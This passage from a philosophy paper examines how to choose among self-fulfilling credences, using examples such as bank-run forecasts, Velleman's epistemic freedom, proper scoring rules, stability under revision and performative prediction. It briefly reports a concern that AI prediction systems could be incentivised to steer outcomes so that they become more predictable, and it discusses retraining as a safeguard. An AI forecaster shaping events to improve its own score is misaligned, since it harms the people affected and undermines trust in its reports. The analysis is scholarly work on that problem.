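The problem is clearer with the threshold truth-teller. Both extremes again have no loss, so every mixture of them is a resting point. Someone who thinks she is 70% likely to adopt 1 then has a credence of 0.7 in the sentence, but 0.7 isn't self-consistent there. So mixtures of the extremes don't in general pick out the self-consistent credences. They do in the Leap only because every credence there is self-consistent.

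### Velleman's epistemic freedom

David Velleman's "Epistemic Freedom" (1989) gives the permissive view a more familiar example, deciding what to do. According to Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman thinks that intending to do something is believing that you will do it as a result of having that very belief.

Suppose a café customer does whatever she sincerely says she will do. She may say either "I'll have tea" or "I'll have coffee" because, although the two are incompatible, whichever she says will be true. She may not say "I'll have both and neither", or that it will rain, because saying these things wouldn't make them true. A friend who knows that she always orders tea would be wrong to predict coffee, but she could predict it herself and be right, because she would then order it.

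Velleman uses this to explain why the future feels open. Prior causes may already have determined that she will have tea. Even so, if she had said "coffee", that would have been true. He thinks people mistake this freedom in what they can say about the future for the future itself being undetermined.

Reaber has a case that comes between Bob's leap and the café. A king holds you captive as his adviser. Each morning he sends you a prisoner's file, has a mind reader measure your credence that the prisoner will be executed, and arranges for the execution to have exactly that chance of happening. The outcome map is the same as in the Leap, f(p) = p. At first you would probably struggle to bring your credences into line with your wishes, but after many mornings you might think of yourself as deciding each prisoner's fate. Reaber asks how this differs from forming the belief that you will be watching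 channel seven by deciding to press "7" on the remote control, which nobody would call irrational. He leaves the question open. But if every credence is epistemically allowed, the adviser is free to be moved by mercy without making any error about the facts.

Velleman's critics, including Rae Langton, Kieran Setiya and Sarah Paul, insist that a rational belief must be based on evidence one already has. Velleman says this overgeneralises from ordinary cases, in which believing something doesn't affect whether it is true.

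A different objection is that decisions aren't predictions. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but you haven't thereby decided to. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but that view rests on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, also sees difficulties for accounts that treat decisions as beliefs that evidence doesn't constrain. If these critics are right, our freedom to choose between tea and coffee tells us little about freedom of belief. The permissive view would lose its most familiar example, but this wouldn't affect the argument from the Principal Principle, which doesn't mention intentions.

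### The dispute over uniqueness

Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence supports at most one attitude to any proposition. Most arguments against it concern evidence that is hard to weigh. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, describes friends following the count in the 2020 US presidential election on the same news websites, some nearly certain of a Biden victory and others withholding judgement. Perhaps they were all rational, but a defender of uniqueness can answer that some of them weighed the evidence slightly badly. The defender cannot give that answer in self-fulfilling cases, where the evidence is simple and the reasoner has understood it perfectly. These cases also threaten uniqueness not just for two people with different standards but for a single person, who could rationally have held a different credence.

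Drake (2017), in *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth*, describes Ian, who has a dangerous illness. Ian knows that he will survive if he believes he will, and die if he believes he won't. Life after the illness would be so hard that he is torn about whether he wants to survive, and he has no more reason to expect that he will form one belief than the other.

Drake argues that Ian isn't required to suspend judgement, though that is the natural advice when the reasons on each side are equal. If a car pulls into your drive and two of your friends own that model, you shouldn't believe that it is one friend and not the other. But either belief Ian could form is guaranteed to be true, and he would give up that guarantee by suspending judgement. Drake adds that because the two beliefs are equally reasonable, neither is uniquely rational. In case concern for Ian's life is swaying our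 verdict, Drake also describes Hannah, who tries a handstand on a whim and doesn't care whether it works. Her belief settles whether she succeeds. She likes to believe truths, so she believes that she will fail.

Drake then uses Roger White's argument for uniqueness against its defenders. White argued that if evidence allowed two opposite beliefs, forming one of them would be no better than taking a pill that induces a belief at random. He made an exception for anyone who could reasonably suppose that picking a pill arbitrarily would most likely lead to the truth. Ian can suppose this, since either pill would give him a true belief.

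Raleigh (2017), in *Another Argument against Uniqueness*, states the principle behind such verdicts. If you know that a belief would be true if you held it, you may hold it, provided you have no evidence that your reasoning is faulty. He extends this to credences: if you know that having credence n would give the proposition a probability of n, you may have credence n. A converse principle forbids any credence that you know would not match the resulting probability. Together, the two principles allow every fixed point and no other credence. Unlike Lewis's principle, Raleigh's permits credences rather than requiring them, so it can apply to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 at once.

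Someone might reject Raleigh's principle on the grounds that rational belief should follow what the evidence indicates is true now, whatever believing would bring about. Raleigh answers with the sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". Your evidence could show that this is true of you now, but it would stop being true if you came to believe it was raining. A rule based only on how things stand beforehand would allow you to believe the sentence. So even to rule out a belief, we have to consider how things would be once we held it.

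The principle may still need limits. Willard-Kyle, in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, argues that there are self-fulfilling propositions about one's own beliefs that one can't be wrong about but still shouldn't believe, because believing them would immediately make one's beliefs as a whole worse. This objection could apply to the threshold truth-teller, which is about one's own credence. But moving that credence to 0 or 1 doesn't obviously make one's other beliefs worse, and the same is true of the forecasts for the bank.

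Defenders of uniqueness have two main replies. One is to restrict the thesis. In *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, Ross (2021) rejects four supposed counterexamples but accepts a fifth, from Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum, in which God promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't. Ross therefore limits uniqueness to attitudes whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether one comes to hold them. He considers this a minor concession, because the thesis was meant to rule out arbitrary beliefs about matters such as a defendant's guilt. But it fully concedes the permissive view of fixed points, since that view is about cases where accuracy does depend on the attitude one holds.

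The other reply is that the two believers have different evidence, because each knows his own credence. One Bob knows that his is 0.9, and the other knows that his is 0.1. Each Bob's evidence fits only one credence, so the case doesn't refute uniqueness.

This reply correctly describes the two Bobs after they have made up their minds. But before that, they had the same evidence, and it didn't lead to either answer. Bob gets the evidence that supports 0.9 only when he adopts 0.9. Reaber makes the same point about conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences based on evidence. We can describe Bob's change as conditionalizing on the fact that his credence is now 0.9, but he couldn't have used this method to reach 0.9, because he would have needed to have that credence already. The reply technically preserves uniqueness, but it doesn't reduce the number of options Bob has at the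 edge of the chasm.

### What the permissive view leaves undecided

The permissive view lets someone who already has a self-consistent credence keep it, but it offers much less guidance to someone who hasn't formed one. If a new forecaster asks what to print about the bank, the only advice is to choose 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. She may be able to predict her own choice, as the forecaster who had already covered fifty banks could, but that prediction wouldn't help her choose.

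A permissivist can say that epistemology shouldn't single out one self-consistent credence. Ethics doesn't require us to support one of two equally good charities over the other, and we don't conclude that ethics is incomplete. Where the options differ in their effects, as they do for the bank's depositors, practical reasons can decide between them.

Permission can also cause trouble when what someone believes today depends on what she will believe tomorrow. Reaber gives the example of a mind reader who measures your credence in an event on Monday and again on Tuesday, then sets the event's chance to the difference between the two. If you hold the same credence on both days, the chance is 0, so 0 is the only credence you can correctly hold throughout. But if you hold 0 on Monday, any credence y on Tuesday will make the chance y, which puts you in Bob's position. If every credence is then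 allowed, you cannot conclude on Monday from the rules of rationality alone that you will stay at 0, and unless you are sure that you will, 0 is the wrong credence to have on Monday.

The view has a worse problem when two people make forecasts. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts of a run on the same bank, and depositors respond to the average. One editor prints 10% and the other 90%, each choosing a number that would have been correct if both had printed it. The average is 50%, which makes the chance of a run about 50%, so both forecasts are badly wrong. Both are wrong whenever the editors choose different fixed points, and if each picks one of the three at random, they agree only a third of the time.

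None of this shows that one of the three forecasts is more rational than the others. The editors need a convention, as the drivers do. They can agree on one by telephone, or the second to publish can copy the first. If they can't communicate, each has to guess which number will stand out to the other. "Print the lowest" would work as well as "print the highest", as long as both follow the same rule.

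## Choosing the most accurate credence

A convention such as "print the lowest" would coordinate the two editors, but it gives neither of them a reason to prefer that number to the others. Accuracy might give them one. Each fixed point matches the chance it produces, but some are still closer to the truth than others. A forecast of 10% is usually off by 0.1, because the run usually doesn't happen, while a forecast of 60% is always off by at least 0.4. According to the accuracy principle, a reasoner should choose the fixed point with the lowest expected inaccuracy.

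### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a credence once the truth comes out. One is the Brier rule, whose penalty is the squared error we used for Bob's leap. Suppose the chance of an event is q and a credence of x can't affect it. The expected loss is then

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't contain x, so the loss can be reduced only by bringing x closer to q. This scoring rule is strictly proper, which means that someone who thinks the chance is q always expects a lower loss from a credence of q than from any other. The logarithmic rule, whose loss is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't, is also strictly proper.

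Some natural measures fail this test. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of absolute distance, which measures the inaccuracy of a credence x as 1 − x if the proposition is true and x if it is false, without squaring. Suppose a ball will be drawn at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour is off by 2/3 for the colour drawn and by 1/3 for each of the others, a total of 4/3. A person with a credence of 0 in each colour is off by a total of only 1, whichever ball is drawn. Absolute distance therefore rates the second person as more accurate, even though she is certain that the ball will be none of the three colours.

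At a fixed point p, the credence equals the chance, so the first term of the Brier formula is 0 and the expected loss is p(1 − p), as it was for Bob. This loss is 0 only when p is 0 or 1. On an ordinary question, a forecaster can't reduce this remaining loss, and even the best forecaster loses 0.25 on a fair coin. But when belief influences the event, choosing a credence also means choosing how uncertain the event will be. A fixed point farther from 1/2 then always has a lower expected Brier loss than a nearer one, which gives a reason for the "farthest" rule that Reaber considered.

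### The Leap under two decision theories

Greaves's evidential and causal theories also favour certainty. Like her deliberational theory, they treat credences as options, and we can set each option's utility to minus its Brier loss.

The evidential theory evaluates an option by how things are likely to turn out given that you take it. Bob clears the chasm with probability q given that he adopts credence q, so his expected utility is −q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0 or 1.

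The causal theory evaluates an option by what it would bring about. Bob calculates each option's expected utility under each hypothesis about how his credence affects his chance, then averages the results, weighted by his confidence in each hypothesis. In the Leap, he is certain that a credence of q would give him a chance of q, so he has nothing to average and the expected utility is again −q(1 − q). Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reach the same formula for the value of adopting a credence, though they deny that this value determines what Bob should believe.

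The two theories agree because Bob's credence is connected with his success only by causing it. Suppose instead that confidence has no effect on jumping, but a gene gives people both confidence and strong legs, so that people with a credence of q still succeed with frequency q. The evidential calculation stays the same, because adopting a high credence would still be evidence that Bob has strong legs. The causal calculation changes, because his credence cannot strengthen his legs. If he currently thinks his chance of success is r, adopting a credence of q has an expected loss of (q − r)² + r(1 − r), which is lowest when q = r. Under the causal theory, he should therefore keep his current credence, even if it is 0.5.

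Neither theory restricts Bob to fixed points. This makes no difference in the Leap, where every credence is a fixed point. But in the bank run, some forecasts that aren't fixed points score better than any that are, so the accuracy principle has to include the restriction.

### Why the middle fixed point never wins

The Brier rule ranks 0.6 last among the three forecasts for the bank, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule can rank it first. By their Proposition 4, if a fixed point is a weighted average of other fixed points, then at least one other fixed point has a better expected score. The best-scoring fixed points are therefore extreme points of the set, meaning points that aren't weighted averages of the others. With two possible outcomes, the extreme points are the lowest and highest fixed points.

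The proof compares a forecaster who always reports 0.6, whatever the chance q of a run, with one who always reports the true chance. The first forecaster's expected loss is an average of two penalties with weights q and 1 − q, so its graph against q is a straight line. Under the Brier rule the line is 0.16q + 0.36(1 − q), which gives 0.34 at q = 0.1, 0.24 at q = 0.6 and 0.18 at q = 0.9. Because the rule is strictly proper, the second forecaster's expected loss is below this line everywhere except at q = 0.6, where both make the same report.

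The fixed point 0.6 is a weighted average of the other two, with weight 3/8 on 0.1 and 5/8 on 0.9. Because the line is straight, its height at 0.6 is the same weighted average of its heights at 0.1 and 0.9, which is 3/8 × 0.34 + 5/8 × 0.18 = 0.24. The honest forecaster's losses at 0.1 and 0.9 are both below the line, so their weighted average is below 0.24. At least one of them must then be below 0.24, so 0.6 isn't the best fixed point. The same argument works for any other strictly proper rule, although the line and the curve beneath it are different. In mathematical terms, the honest forecaster's expected loss is strictly concave, or equivalently, her expected score is strictly convex.

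The argument also works for forecasts with more outcomes. Suppose a bank may survive, fail or be bought by a rival. Three of the forecast's fixed points each give a different outcome a probability of 0.8 and the other two outcomes 0.1 each, and a fourth gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The fourth is the average of the other three, so no strictly proper rule ranks it first. If none of the fixed points is an average of the others, the proposition doesn't rule any of them out, and the choice among them depends on the scoring rule.

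### Ties

The table applies the Brier rule to the three running cases.

| Case | Fixed points | Expected loss | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Threshold truth-teller | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 and 1 |
| The Leap | every p from 0 to 1 | p(1 − p) | 0 and 1 |

Like the "farthest" rule, the principle leaves two candidates in each case. For the bank, it rules out 60% but leaves both 10% and 90%, and the choice between those two matters most to depositors.

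The tie in the bank case arises because the Brier rule gives p and 1 − p the same expected loss, and 0.1 and 0.9 add up to 1. Each has an expected loss of 0.09. If the highest fixed point were 0.89, its loss would be 0.0979 and the principle would favor 0.1. If it were 0.91, its loss would be 0.0819 and the principle would favor 0.91. A tiny difference in how depositors respond to forecasts would thus determine whether the newspaper should print 10% or 91%. The tie between 0 and 1 is more robust because both credences match the truth perfectly.

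Counting a person's other credences may break even this tie, since accuracy measures usually score all of them together. Suppose that if Bob clears the chasm, he will toss a fair coin to decide whether to have dinner at an inn. If he is certain that he will clear it, his credence in the dinner should be 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.25. If he is certain that he will fall, he can also be certain that he won't have dinner, and his expected loss is zero on both questions. By this principle, Bob should then be certain that he will fall, because his evening is easier to predict if he dies.

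### Lopsided scoring rules

Since the bank's tie comes from the symmetry of the Brier rule, an asymmetric rule might break it. One strictly proper rule charges a forecast of x

- 1 − 3x² + 2x³ if the run happens;
- 2x³ if it doesn't.

Like the Brier rule, this rule gives zero loss for being certain and right. But the loss is 2 for being certain of a run that never comes, and only 1 for being certain that there will be no run when there is one. The expected loss at a fixed point p is p(1 − p)(1 + p), which is 0.099 at 0.1 and 0.171 at 0.9, so 0.1 is the better credence under this rule. Under the mirror-image rule, which penalizes missed runs more than false alarms, 0.9 is better.

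Neither rule breaks the tie for the threshold truth-teller, because both still give zero loss at 0 and 1. To break it, a rule must assign different losses to being certain of a truth and being certain that a falsehood is false. The simplest way is to add a constant k to the Brier loss whenever the event happens, whatever the credence. On an ordinary question, this adds kq to the expected loss of every credence, so the best credence is still q and the rule is still strictly proper. At a fixed point p, however, the expected loss becomes p(1 − p) + kp. Any positive k, however small, then favours 0.1 over 0.9 for the bank and 0 over 1 for the truth-teller, while any negative k reverses both rankings.

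In effect, k is a penalty for letting the event happen. We can't find its proper value by considering accuracy on ordinary questions, because the best credences there are the same for every value of k. A forecaster who chose a positive k to favour 0.1 would just be expressing her preference for no run.

The lopsided rule is harder to dismiss, because it penalises errors rather than the run itself. Whether it can be more than a preference depends on what justifies a scoring rule. James Joyce, who developed an influential argument from accuracy to the laws of probability, thought that the reasons for using a measure should be purely epistemic. According to *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, he stressed that they do not depend on any particular person's preferences or interests. It is hard to see what reason of this kind could favour the lopsided rule. A general view about truth and falsehood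 is not enough, because we can apply the same rule to the sentence "The bank will not suffer a run", and it then favours a low credence in that sentence and so a 90% chance of a run. To choose 0.1, we need a reason to apply the rule to one sentence and not to its negation.

The mathematical arguments for particular accuracy measures don't break the tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two that single out the Brier score, which would leave the tie in place. Another allows any continuous strictly proper rule that adds up the scores of separate credences, including both the lopsided rule and its mirror image.

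Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, take a more personal view of scoring rules, as representing how much an individual values believing truths and not believing falsehoods. A forecaster might then mind false alarms more than missed bank runs. This preference is about errors, and she might hold it even if she had no opinion about the bank.

Levinstein instead argues on practical grounds, using a theorem that Mark Schervish proved in 1989, that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face. Suppose a regulator can take various steps against a bank, each worthwhile only if the chance of a run exceeds some threshold. We can measure the inaccuracy of her credence by the average harm from the mistakes it would lead her to make. This gives the Brier rule if all thresholds matter equally, and the lopsided rule that chooses 0.1 if they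 matter in proportion to their size. So a regulator who mostly expects to consider drastic steps, such as closing the bank, has a reason to use the lopsided rule other than wanting the bank to survive. But it is odd for her to count the harm of closing a bank by mistake and ignore the harm of the run, and once she counts both, she is choosing the forecast for its practical effects.

Designers of scoring rules can favour one fixed point over others without meaning to. Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential rules for yes-or-no questions that keep the best-scoring report close to a fixed point. If the slope of the outcome map is at most 1 and the designer tolerates an error of 0.01, such a rule penalises a misreport near 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as a similar one near 1/2. When there are several fixed points, the rule favours the highest, and its mirror image favours the lowest.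 Both encourage nearly honest forecasts, but in the bank example the first rewards a forecast near 90% and the second a forecast near 10%.

### Making the world easier to predict

Following the accuracy principle sometimes means choosing a forecast that is accurate because it makes the world more predictable. Suppose another bank has fixed points at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95. Their expected Brier losses are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.0475, so the newspaper would follow the principle by printing 95%. The bank would probably have survived a forecast of 40%, but it will almost certainly suffer a run after a forecast of 95%. Oesterheld and colleagues, who are concerned with AI systems built only to make predictions, think it is undesirable for such systems to have an incentive to make outcomes more predictable, even if their forecasts are approximately accurate.

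A defender can reply that the principle judges forecasts only by their accuracy. If printing 95% would ruin depositors, the newspaper has a strong practical reason not to print it, just as a doctor may have a reason not to learn something that would distress a patient. This reply answers the complaint that the principle is callous, but it doesn't explain why a more predictable world should make a belief more rational.

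The defender might reply that people often make the world predictable so that they can have accurate beliefs about it. Someone who always hangs her keys on the same hook does so partly to know where they are. But hanging up keys is an action, and she can reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. We don't think her beliefs are less rational if she leaves her keys in different places and is suitably unsure where they are. The defender can get a rule about belief from this example only by claiming that a belief deserves credit for accuracy that it causes, a claim Konek and Levinstein reject.

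Another possible defence is that decisive forecasts are more informative. If two weather forecasters are both reliable, but one gives chances of 5% or 95% while the other says 30% every day, the first knows more about the weather. The bank's forecaster, however, knows the same outcome map whether she prints 40% or 95%. Her forecast of 95% has a lower expected loss because it changes the depositors' behaviour.

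The principle also undermines the usual reason for choosing a strictly proper rule, which is that anyone with coherent credences can then regard her own as the most accurate. In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) calls a theory consequentialist if it evaluates a credence only in situations where the person adopts it, and points out that no accuracy measure is strictly proper under such a theory. She notes that Richard Pettigrew endorsed one in 2018. In the Leap, under the Brier rule, adopting a credence of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 and adopting 1 has none, so if Bob's credence is 0.5, he expects to do better by switching to 1. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that classical scoring rules need not be proper when forecasts influence outcomes, and proposes new rules that reward correct forecasts.

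The defender's best answer is to apply the principle in two steps. The first discards every credence that isn't a fixed point. The remaining credences all match the chances they produce, so the scoring rule no longer has to ensure that they do. The second step uses accuracy only to rank them. For a single yes-or-no question, even absolute distance ranks them the same way as the Brier rule, since its expected loss at a fixed point p is 2p(1 − p), twice the Brier rule's. But someone who takes the second step because she cares about accuracy needs a reason other than accuracy for the first, since a discarded credence may have a lower expected loss than any she has kept.

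## Choosing the most stable credence

The accuracy principle rules out 0.6 for the bank because an event with a 60% chance is hard to predict. Another objection to 0.6 is that nobody could hold it for long. Suppose the newspaper means to print 60% but prints 61% by mistake. The chance of a run is then 61.2%, so correcting the forecast to match moves it further from 60%, and the next correction moves it further still. By contrast, if the newspaper means to print 10% but prints 11%, the chance of a run is 10.4%, so correcting the forecast moves it back towards 10%.

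According to the stability principle, a reasoner should prefer a fixed point that her usual way of revising would bring her back to after a small error. In Greaves's deliberational theory, a reasoner also revises until nothing changes, but she does so by shifting probability among the credences she might adopt. Here she instead moves the credence itself towards the chance it produces.

### Repeated and gradual revision

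The simplest rule, repeated revision, replaces a credence p with f(p), the chance that p produces, then does the same with the new credence, and so on. Gradual revision moves only part of the way toward f(p) each time, from p to p + s(f(p) − p), where the step size s is between 0 and 1.

Whether errors shrink depends on the slope m of the outcome map at the fixed point. A small error e in the credence changes the resulting chance by about m × e. Repeated revision therefore multiplies the error by about m each time, and the error dies out if m is between −1 and 1. Gradual revision, which moves the credence only a fraction s of the way to the resulting chance at each step, multiplies the error by about 1 − s(1 − m). For any m below 1, a small enough s keeps this factor between −1 and 1, so the error dies out even if m is very negative.

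The two rules disagree about steeply falling maps. Economists' standard example is a market in which farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price. Suppose the self-consistent price is 10 and the slope is −1.5. Farmers who expect 12 plant too much, and the price falls to 7. If they always expect the latest price, they plant too little the next year and the price rises to 14.5, then falls to 3.25 the year after. But if they move their expectation only halfway towards the latest price each year, the expectation goes from 12 to 9.5 to 10.125 and settles at 10.

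Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, report a theorem about farmers who estimate the price statistically from all past years. This is gradual revision with shrinking steps, because each new year counts for less than the one before. The farmers' expectations converge to the self-consistent price with probability 1 if the slope is below 1, and with probability 0 if it is above 1. The stricter condition for repeated revision applies to people who have no data and must work out the price by reasoning about what the others will plant, assuming the others reason in the same way.

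### The tipping point in the bank run

For the newspaper's bank, the slopes are 0.4 at the fixed point 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Under both rules, 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore stable and 0.6 is unstable. To picture repeated revision, suppose the newspaper covers a great many banks like this one. Each month it prints the same forecast for all of them, and the share that suffer runs becomes the next month's forecast. The table shows what happens if the first forecast is 0.5 or 0.7.

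| Month | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.263 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 12 | 0.103 | 0.891 |

Every starting credence below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. A fixed point's basin is the set of starting credences that lead to it, so 0.6 is the boundary between the two basins. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026), which studies people whose choices depend on what others choose, similarly describes unstable equilibria as tipping points between the stable ones that researchers observe in practice.

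Errors about the outcome map also affect the three points differently. Suppose a run is one percentage point more likely at every forecast than the newspaper thought. The stable points then rise from 10% to 11.8% and from 90% to 92.5%. The unstable point falls from 60% to 55.7%, so the middle forecast makes a run look less likely even though the bank is riskier.

The stability and accuracy principles both rule out 0.6, but they can conflict. Suppose an illegal street party can't happen if nobody expects it, because nobody comes, or if everyone is sure of it, because the police close the street. Let its chance be 2p(1 − p), where p is the published forecast. The fixed points are 0 and 0.5. The accuracy principle favors 0, which has no expected loss. But the slope at 0 is 2, so small deviations from it grow. If a forecast of 1% is repeatedly revised to match the chance it produces, it rises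 to 2%, 4%, 7% and 14%, and reaches 49.7% after eight revisions. The slope at 0.5 is 0, so the stability principle favors 0.5, even though that forecast is as uncertain as a coin toss.

Which credences are stable can also depend on the revision rule. Suppose the central bank reads the newspaper too, and its reactions make the gap between the forecast and the chance of a run four times as large at every p. The coefficient in the outcome map rises from 1.5 to 6. The fixed points are still 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but the slopes there are now −1.4, 1.9 and −0.44, so only 0.9 is stable under repeated revision. A newspaper that starts at 11% then prints 8.7%, 12.0% and 7.5%, and the swings widen until it alternates between about 3.5% and 22.5%. If each month it moves only halfway from its last forecast to the chance of a run that forecast produces, 0.1 is stable again.

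Gradual revision is the better standard, because a reasoner who notices that her corrections overshoot can take smaller steps. If the map is continuous and her steps are small enough, she keeps moving in one direction until she settles at a fixed point. But her choice of step size can then affect which credence she settles on.

### Degrees of stability

Since both 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, a defender of the principle might prefer whichever is more stable. That is 0.1 on two measures, the speed of return and the width of the basin. Each revision removes about 60% of the remaining error near 0.1 but only 36% near 0.9, so cutting a small error to a tenth of its size takes three revisions at 0.1 and six at 0.9. The basin, which is the range of starting credences that lead to a given point, has a width of 0.6 for the lower point and 0.4 for the upper one.

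Slope and basin width can rank the stable points differently. Suppose a bank has fixed points at 0.05, 0.45 and 0.65, with the same form of outcome map and the same coefficient, 1.5. The slopes at the two stable points are 0.64 and 0.82, so errors shrink faster near 0.05. But the basin of 0.65 is wider, because it includes every credence above 0.45. Width also depends on how we measure credence. Statisticians often use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which run from minus infinity to infinity, and on that scale both basins are infinitely wide. The slopes at the fixed points are the same on either scale.

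A third measure of stability is where the forecast would spend most of its time if random disturbances kept pushing it about. In the square diagram, the curve lies below the diagonal between 0.1 and 0.6, and the area between them measures how hard it is for disturbances to push the forecast from 0.1 up past the tipping point at 0.6. That area is 0.0172. The corresponding area between 0.6 and 0.9, which measures how hard it is to push the forecast down from 0.9 past the tipping point, is only 0.0044. If the newspaper revised its forecast gradually, and the disturbances were small and equally strong everywhere, the forecast would eventually spend nearly all its time near 10%, even if it started at 90%.

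*Building a Sovereign Benchmark The Limits of Private Coordination* (2026) finds a similar split in a model of institutions deciding whether to adopt a benchmark. Without noise, the initial share of adopters determines the final share. With a little noise, the long-run distribution can concentrate near one outcome regardless of the start, though the theorem doesn't determine which outcome prevails in a tie. This could favour 0.1 over 0.9 for reasons unrelated to depositors' welfare. However, the distribution concentrates sharply only when the noise is small, and then it takes a very long time to reach. It is also hard to see why a credence today should depend on where random errors would eventually take it.

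Someone who makes a single forecast gains nothing from stability. If the newspaper prints a forecast one point above the self-consistent value, it is off by 0.58 points at 11%, 0.38 points at 91% and only 0.22 points at 61%. The error is smallest at 61%, the unstable point, because the chance there moves most nearly in step with the forecast. Stability helps only someone who will keep revising, and a reasoner who knows the outcome map exactly has no need to revise once she is at 0.6. The principle is therefore most plausible for reasoners who have to learn the map as they go.

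### Performative stability

The machine-learning term "performative stability" could cause confusion here. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic introduced it in 2020 for predictive models that change the data they are later tested on. For example, a credit score can raise a borrower's interest rate and so the risk of default. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces.

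As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a forecast scored by a strictly proper rule is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. Suppose the newspaper prints 60%. The chance of a run is then 60%, and if we hold that chance constant, no other report has a lower expected loss. So 0.6 is performatively stable, just as 0.1 and 0.9 are. Performative stability therefore can't select among fixed points, and it doesn't take into account what would happen after a misprint.

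The 2020 paper's training procedures do treat some fixed points differently from others. In repeated risk minimization, the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, deploys the model that best fits those data, and repeats the process. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast of an event with chance f(p) is f(p), so this is repeated revision. In repeated gradient descent, the developer only adjusts the model slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Under the Brier rule, this is gradual revision, with s equal to twice the step size. Both procedures would move the newspaper's forecast away from 0.6.

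The paper's main theorem guarantees that repeated risk minimization converges to a unique stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. With squared error and a single yes-or-no event, its condition is the same as in Banach's theorem. The convergence theorem, which is central to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), covers only cases with one fixed point, where there is nothing to choose. Without a limit on how sharply the data respond, there may be no stable point. In the original paper's example, which is another form of the liar for credences, retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a random mixture of models can still be stable in such cases.

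Oesterheld and colleagues think retraining could make AI forecasting systems safer. Unlike a system that maximises its expected score, one trained by repeated revision ends up at a fixed point that depends on accidents such as its initial settings, and it doesn't choose that point to serve any goal. This is a reason to leave the selection to chance, but it doesn't show that the selected forecast is more rational than the others.

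Retraining also lets the two editors who printed 10% and 90% for the same bank reach agreement without communicating, because both learn from the same events. Their average forecast of 50% gives a 47.6% chance of a run. If both print the rate they observe, both print 47.6% next time, and their later forecasts fall together to 10%.

This can't be guaranteed in general. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies many learners who retrain at once. It uses a matrix of how far a change by one learner can move another's best response to calculate the factor by which influence grows as it circulates among them. If the factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable outcome, and retraining reaches it from any start. This test is more lenient than an earlier one based on the total size of the influences. For example, if four newspapers are arranged in a ring and each influences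 only the next, with a strength of 0.8, the factor is 0.8 and convergence is guaranteed. The earlier test gives 1.6, which is too high to guarantee convergence. Mahrous and Di Pietro also construct systems with a factor above 1 in which losses keep mounting for a long time however the learners retrain, if each has only local information. For our two editors the factor can reach 1.245, the steepest slope of the bank's curve. They still converge, but the number they reach depends on where they start.

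Developers can also make retraining converge under strong feedback by penalising large predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses outcomes that are partly independent of the prediction and partly proportional to it, with feedback strength β. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, retraining converges if and only if the size of β is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any feedback strength.

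Hardt's basic model has only one fixed point, but we can try the penalty on the bank. With δ = 0.1, each revision replaces p with f(p)/1.1. The only fixed point is now an 8.6% forecast of a run, and repeated revision leads there from every start, even 90%. This forecast is slightly too low, because the true chance of a run is then 9.5%. More seriously, the penalty favours small numbers. If the newspaper forecasts the bank's survival instead of a run, the same penalty leads from every start to an 8.0% forecast of survival, which makes a run about 91% likely. As with the lopsided scoring rule, the result depends on whether we ask about a sentence or its negation.

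### Which expectations people reach

Economists have used stability to choose among self-fulfilling expectations for decades. In a rational expectations equilibrium, people's forecasts match the outcomes those forecasts help produce. When a model has several equilibria, Evans and Honkapohja, in *Learning in macroeconomics*, treat one as plausible only if people could learn it from data, meaning that people whose forecasts started near it would reach it by gradually revising them.

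Their example is a government that pays for its purchases by printing money. A version with small numbers shows how it works. People live for two periods, start with seven chips when young and one when old, and want the product of the chips they consume in the two periods to be as large as possible. The young can sell chips for money and spend the money when they are old. If they expect prices to be multiplied by x, their best plan is to sell (7 − x)/2 chips each. The government buys 1.25 chips per young person with new money, and the old buy the rest. The higher the inflation people expect, the fewer chips they sell, and the larger the share that goes to the government. If expectations stay at x from one period to the next, prices are in fact multiplied by

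(7 − x)/(7 − x − 2.5).

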